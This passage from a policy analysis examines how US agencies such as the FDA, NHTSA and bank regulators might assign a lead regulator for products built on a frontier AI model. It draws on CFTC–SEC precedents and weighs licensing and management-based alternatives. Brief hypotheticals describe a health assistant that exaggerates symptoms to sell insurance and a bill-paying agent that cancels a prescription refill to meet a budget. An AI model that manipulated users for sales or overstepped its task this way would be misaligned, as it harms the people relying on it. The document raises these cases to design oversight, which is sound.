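A shared file would give the FDA, bank examiners and NHTSA the same facts about Larch, but each would still decide alone. The FDA's system for combination products goes further by putting one center in charge. Regulators of frontier models could adopt just part of that system.

### Choosing a lead by what the product does

The FDA picks a lead center based on which part of a product contributes most to its intended therapeutic effect. That test can't work for a model like Larch. Suppose 40 percent of its use is programming, 10 percent is health questions and 2 percent is loan applications. If the most common use determined the lead regulator, the insulin app would have none, because no agency regulates programming.

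Unlike the model inside it, a deployed product usually has one main purpose. Under an adapted test, an official would ask which function contributes most to the purpose the company intends for the product. If the answer was unclear, the official could follow the FDA's two fallback steps, choosing among agencies instead of FDA centers.

Suppose a health assistant tells people whether their symptoms need a doctor and also sells them health insurance for a commission. Most people would open the app for the health advice, so the FDA would lead. But states regulate most insurance sales in the United States, and FDA reviewers know little about them. More fundamentally, selling insurance does nothing for anyone's symptoms. The drug on a stent, by contrast, helps keep the artery open, so one center can judge how well both parts achieve the same effect. The app combines two products in one conversation,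 and two regulators could handle them separately.

The risk is that neither regulator would check how the two functions affect each other. The assistant might exaggerate symptoms because frightened people buy more insurance. The company could test for this by running the same 1,000 symptom descriptions with the sales function on and off. If the app sent 120 people to a doctor with sales off and 180 with sales on, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, even if each answer looked defensible by itself. A lead regulator would be useful mainly because it could require that test.

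An agent that pays medical bills is easier to assign to a lead regulator. It checks each bill against the patient's insurance and pays from a bank account. It doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, so its main function is financial. But several agencies regulate finance. If a national bank offers the agent, the OCC supervises the bank. If a start-up offers it, the company may need state licenses instead. The CFPB's rules on electronic payments could apply in either case.

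The assignment could also become wrong without any change to the software. Reed and colleagues point out that the user of an AI agent sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. A patient who asks an agent to keep medical spending below $300 a month may expect it to dispute bills, but the agent might cancel a prescription refill. The official should look at what the agent can do as well as what the company says it is for. An agent that can pay bills but can't contact a pharmacy is a financial product. If the company later connects the agent to pharmacies, the company should have to ask for a new assignment.

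A voice assistant in a car might give directions, play music and change lanes on request. Drivers may value the directions most, although the lane changes are far more dangerous, and the FDA's test is based on how much each function contributes, not how dangerous it is. Choosing a lead regulator is still easy here, because NHTSA is the only federal agency with authority over the vehicle's equipment. But if the same assistant, with the same memory of its user, also runs on the driver's phone, answers health questions there and pays for parking, the choice is harder because it is no longer clear where one product ends and another begins.

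| Product | Likely lead | Where the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Health assistant that sells insurance | FDA | The two functions don't serve one purpose, and states regulate insurance |
| Agent that pays medical bills | A financial regulator | Several agencies share finance, and the agent may make medical choices |
| Voice assistant in a car | NHTSA | The assistant may also work outside the car |

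The choice of lead regulator also matters more between agencies than between centers inside the FDA. A combination product has to meet similar standards for each part whichever center leads. But NHTSA can't normally make a carmaker wait for approval, so choosing between NHTSA and the FDA could decide whether anyone reviews a product before it goes on sale.

Many AI products would never need the test, because they have one obvious regulator. Nobody seems to have counted how many fall under two or more, so it is hard to say how much work an assignment office would have.

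### Who could make a binding decision

The president has gained more power to make agencies cooperate. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy. ABC News' *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (2026) reports that the decision ends job protections at more than two dozen independent agencies. A president could now tell the heads of two such agencies to agree on a lead regulator, and dismiss either one for refusing. The Federal Reserve may be an exception, since the Court had temporarily blocked the president from firing one of its governors.

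The president's power to fire officials doesn't include the power to move legal authority between their agencies. An executive order could create an office that recommends a lead regulator within 60 days, and agencies might usually follow its advice. But the order couldn't make a bank examiner's approval count as FDA clearance, or stop a state from enforcing its insurance law. A decision that bound all these regulators would need a statute.

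Congress has already written one for two separate agencies. A section of the U.S. Code from 2010 covers new financial products that may be partly securities, which the SEC regulates, and partly futures, which mostly belong to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It works as follows:

1. The company may notify both agencies at once. If it doesn't, the agency that receives the proposal must tell the other within five business days of noticing the overlap.
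2. Within 21 days of a notice, the CFTC may ask the SEC whether the product is a security, or the SEC may ask the CFTC whether it is a futures product.
3. The agency that receives the question must answer within 120 days, in an order that gives reasons.
4. The other agency then has 60 days to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. A challenge suspends the order, and the court must not favor either agency's view.

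This is the closest precedent for an AI assignment office, though it settles a product's legal status rather than appointing a lead reviewer. It is also slow, since the first answer can take 141 days after the notice. Larch's developer updates the model every 60 days, so it would have replaced the model twice by then. Under a CFTC rule, eCFR's *Staying of certification and tolling of review period pending jurisdictional determination*, the agency's own review period can also pause while the question is open. A sensible AI statute would assign the product and its permitted functions, so a new model version wouldn't reopen the question.

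The 2010 law also lacks the FDA's rule that the company's choice of center prevails if the FDA misses its deadline. That rule would be risky between agencies, because a company could recommend the agency that reviews nothing before sale and hope for a delay. It would be safer for both agencies to keep their full authority until someone decided between them.

Congress has also tried a more mechanical test. The U.S. Code's *Exclusion of certain other identified banking products* bars the CFTC from regulating a hybrid product that is "predominantly" a banking product. A product qualifies if the buyer pays in full at the start, owes nothing more later, and faces no margin calls as prices move, and if the product isn't marketed as a futures contract. Anyone can check these conditions by reading the contract and the advertising. Before acting on a hybrid product, the CFTC must seek the Federal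 Reserve's agreement, and the Federal Reserve can take a dispute to court.

A similar checklist for AI might cover whether a product gives advice about a particular patient, whether it can move money, and whether it can control a vehicle. This would be quicker than weighing contributions but easier to game, since a company could change the answer by removing one function.

Even clear procedures won't keep these decisions out of court. In 2020 the SEC ordered that a product based on a stock-volatility index be treated as a future, and a futures exchange sued. The D.C. Circuit threw out the order in July 2023 because the SEC hadn't adequately explained it, according to Jones Day's *SEC Rebuked for Failing to Explain Why It Declined to Regulate* (2023). A company that had built an AI product around such an order could have spent nearly three years following the wrong rules.

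### One rule set with named additions

AI companies could follow one base set of rules plus additions for each sector, much as factories that make combination products do, but somebody would first have to choose the base. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes two candidates: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organization, and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Agarwal and Nene also find that broad rules often lack the detailed test methods needed to apply them, so either document would be only a starting point.

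A workable version might look like this.

| Rule set | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Base, for every company | A named person in charge, version records, tests before release, checks on suppliers, an incident log, a procedure for updates |
| Medical additions | Clinical tests of the finished product, reports of injuries, FDA clearance where the law requires it |
| Lending additions | Validation by people who can delay a launch, records that support each refusal, tests for unfair treatment |
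| Vehicle additions | Tests of slow or lost connections, evidence for each safety claim, crash reports |
| Additions for frontier developers | Tests for dangerous abilities, protection against theft of the model, reviews before staff use a new model |

How many requirements a lead regulator could eliminate depends on how much the existing rules overlap. Suppose three regulators each have 100 requirements. If 60 are the same for all three, a company has to meet 180 different requirements instead of 300, or 40 percent fewer. If only 20 are the same, it has to meet 260, or about 13 percent fewer. Someone would have to compare the actual rules line by line to find out which case is closer to reality.

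Agencies could start on this without a new law. Each could announce that it accepts the base as evidence for part of its own requirements, much as American and European aviation authorities accept the same software standard. But a certificate would show only that a company has procedures, and a company could keep perfect version records for an app that gives dangerous advice.

### Who would supply the experts

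When the FDA's drug center has a question about an injector, it can ask engineers in the device center. A bank examiner with a question about jailbreaks would need similar experts to ask. In the United States, the obvious place to find them is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models.

CAISI may already lack the staff for its own work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan to make developers pass an assessment before release, and warns that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

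If sector regulators sent CAISI 300 questions a year and each took one expert two weeks, the work would fill 600 weeks, or about 13 full-time jobs. That is a small staff for a government, but the experts would be hard to find. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write that the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models scientifically, and that these people increasingly work for private companies. The paper suggests scholarships in return for public service, stable careers for evaluators, and rules on conflicts of interest. A shared pool of experts would at least stop the FDA, the banking agencies and NHTSA from competing to hire the same few people.

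An agency that requests a consultation from another should pay for it, because FDA reviewers sometimes gave unpaid consultations a low priority. Federal agencies can already buy services from one another.

Deciding what the testers may pass on is a harder problem. Developers often show government testers their models voluntarily, and they may reveal less if a weakness could later block a medical product. Because of this concern, Ritchie proposes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Britain keep AISI separate from a new regulator and strictly limit what the two share. That would protect voluntary testing but make consultation less useful. A compromise would be to let testers answer general questions freely and require developers to disclose specific faults themselves.

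Most of the countries that Schwab's team examined haven't made this connection either. Only nine of the 144 bodies they recorded were dedicated AI regulators. Where a law named an independent monitor, they found that it was always a body originally set up for another purpose, such as a court or a certification body, and never an AI institute.

### A single agency or a license for each model

Some people would rather have one strong AI regulator than a system for coordinating many. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes requiring a government license for every frontier model, based on independent audits.

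The best argument for approval before release is that a company cares most about a regulator's opinion when it needs the regulator's approval to sell anything. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that the FDA's demand for evidence before sale blocked bad drugs and also made companies find out how their products worked. Much of modern knowledge about medicines grew from that. AI developers might learn more about their models under the same pressure.

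Ritchie also argues that regulating the companies that train models is more efficient. If every product needs a model that resists jailbreaks, a government can ask those few companies to address jailbreaks once, or ask thousands of intermediaries that lack the means. Ritchie compares this to how governments regulate both the way people drive and whether cars have seat belts.

The AI Now Institute nevertheless thinks the FDA's method fits finished applications best. For the underlying model, it may be impossible to list all the potential harms in advance and test for them. Wang and colleagues explain that a general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how it performs at a particular job. A test of a tumor detector, by contrast, has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and another team can repeat it. Critics of licensing, such as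 Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, also warn that it could cause technological stagnation.

The heads of the leading laboratories disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants an agency like the FAA that could block a release, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the SEC oversees. As Nguyen and colleagues describe Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first but later required to deploy models in the United States. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind.

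These bodies would test for hacking, biological weapons and deception, but the FDA would still have to decide whether an insulin app gave safe doses, so none of them would really be a lead regulator in the FDA's sense.

### Sector regulators alone

At the other extreme, existing agencies could regulate AI without any new body. In comments to the White House science office, ICLE, a research center for law and economics, argues that laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety already cover most harm from AI. It also argues that regulators who wait can write better rules because they will have seen what goes wrong. ICLE proposes that the White House budget office coordinate guidance so that agencies don't interpret their laws in conflicting ways.

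ICLE's main example is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress kept the FAA in charge of licensing launches but restricted new passenger safety rules while the industry was young. Companies had to give passengers written warnings of the risks and obtain their consent. ICLE credits this policy with helping to build a thriving industry and giving the FAA flight data for later rules.

The comparison is weaker for many uses of AI. A space tourist knows they are boarding a rocket, but a loan applicant may not know that a model read the application, and people harmed by a cyberattack never agreed to the risk. Waiting also works best when early failures are small enough to learn from, so it suits a tool that drafts hospital letters better than a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

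ICLE makes a good point about rules written for people. General Motors asked NHTSA in January 2018 to exempt a self-driving car from some standards. NHTSA took 15 months just to seek public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020. A lead regulator wouldn't have helped, because only one agency was involved.

### Rules for the firm that develops the model

Congress has mostly considered rules for developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, 2026, would set requirements that vary with the developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

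Regulating the firm avoids some of the problems caused by frequent model updates. Larch may change six times a year while its developer keeps the same managers, security and testing team. Rules for the firm can also cover models that it uses internally and never sells. But a firm's size is an imperfect guide to danger, since a small company could build or adapt a dangerous model.

These rules would also leave most of the work on individual products to the regulators that do it now. An earlier draft bill left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Regulators would still need the evidence that only those companies hold.

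### Management-based regulation

Coglianese and Crum reach their preferred approach by criticizing the alternatives. They argue that regulators can't prescribe the design of models that vary so much and change so quickly, and that regulators can set performance standards only for problems they can identify and measure. They add that companies that must publish test results can find ways to score well, and that liability takes effect after someone has been hurt.

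They would instead require each company to manage its own risks and prove that it does. Larch's developer would write a plan that lists likely uses, the dangers of each, and the tests and safeguards it has chosen. It would carry out the plan, revise it after checking the results, and exchange reports of problems with its customers. Government or private auditors would inspect the plan and the work, and could do so at short notice after a serious fault.

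This approach makes the people who know most about the model responsible for finding its risks. It also accommodates changes to the model, because an update triggers the same process again. Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar view because current tests are weak. They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model at a single point in time.

The obvious danger is that companies will assume in their paperwork what they are supposed to prove, as happened in the Nimrod's safety case. Coglianese and Crum accept that companies may relax if nobody watches them, and say regulators will need money, technical tools and talented staff, so their method doesn't remove the shortage of experts. It is a good candidate for the base set of rules, but it wouldn't replace sector regulators, because it gives little guidance on matters such as how accurate an insulin dose must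 be.

### Objections to a lead regulator

Companies might try to choose the most lenient regulator. The maker of the health assistant could describe it as an insurance tool with some wellness tips and hope to avoid the FDA. An office that checked the product's actual functions and permissions would catch the crudest attempts. A stronger safeguard is to let the lead regulator coordinate reviews without canceling any other agency's requirements. Companies would then gain little from choosing a lenient lead, but the arrangement would also save them less work. Nobody knows how many companies would try to choose their regulator, because no such office exists.

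The industry might also capture the lead regulator. Nguyen and colleagues compare a testing body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies' fees came from the firms whose debt they rated. The AI Now Institute raises a similar worry about the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. Nguyen and colleagues would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards, and would tie long-term funding to guaranteed access to models. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tried them on frontier models. They also don't protect against political pressure. The president can now dismiss more agency heads, which makes it easier to pressure one lead regulator than several.

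A mistake by the lead regulator could spread to every sector that relied on it. Suppose three agencies each independently have a 10 percent chance of missing a fault in Larch. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1 percent, though the chance that at least one does is about 27 percent. If they all rely on a single lead that also has a 10 percent chance of missing it, the chance that the fault is missed for all three sectors rises to 10 percent.

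| | Three independent reviews | One lead, equally careful | One lead, twice as careful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance that at least one sector is exposed | 27% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that all three are exposed | 0.1% | 10% | 5% |
| Average number of sectors exposed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

A lead regulator as careful as the separate agencies would expose the same number of sectors on average, but the failures would happen at the same time. Whether that is worse depends on the fault. Three small problems in different years may be easier to handle than one that reaches hospitals, banks and cars together. A better-staffed lead would reduce the average harm but still make a simultaneous failure far more likely than independent reviews would. The real figures could differ greatly from these, because nobody has measured how often agencies reviewing the same model make the same mistake.

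Finally, a lead regulator could end the second checks that overlapping authority sometimes provides. One remedy is to let every agency see the full evidence and publish any disagreement. Another is to have a team that hasn't seen the first result do a complete second review of a random sample of products. The sample would have to be fairly large. If the second team found no serious missed faults in 20 products, then by the 3/n rule the lead probably misses them in fewer than 15 percent of cases. With 60 products, the limit would fall to 5 percent. Few language-model devices have been cleared so far, so it may be years before there are 60 to check.
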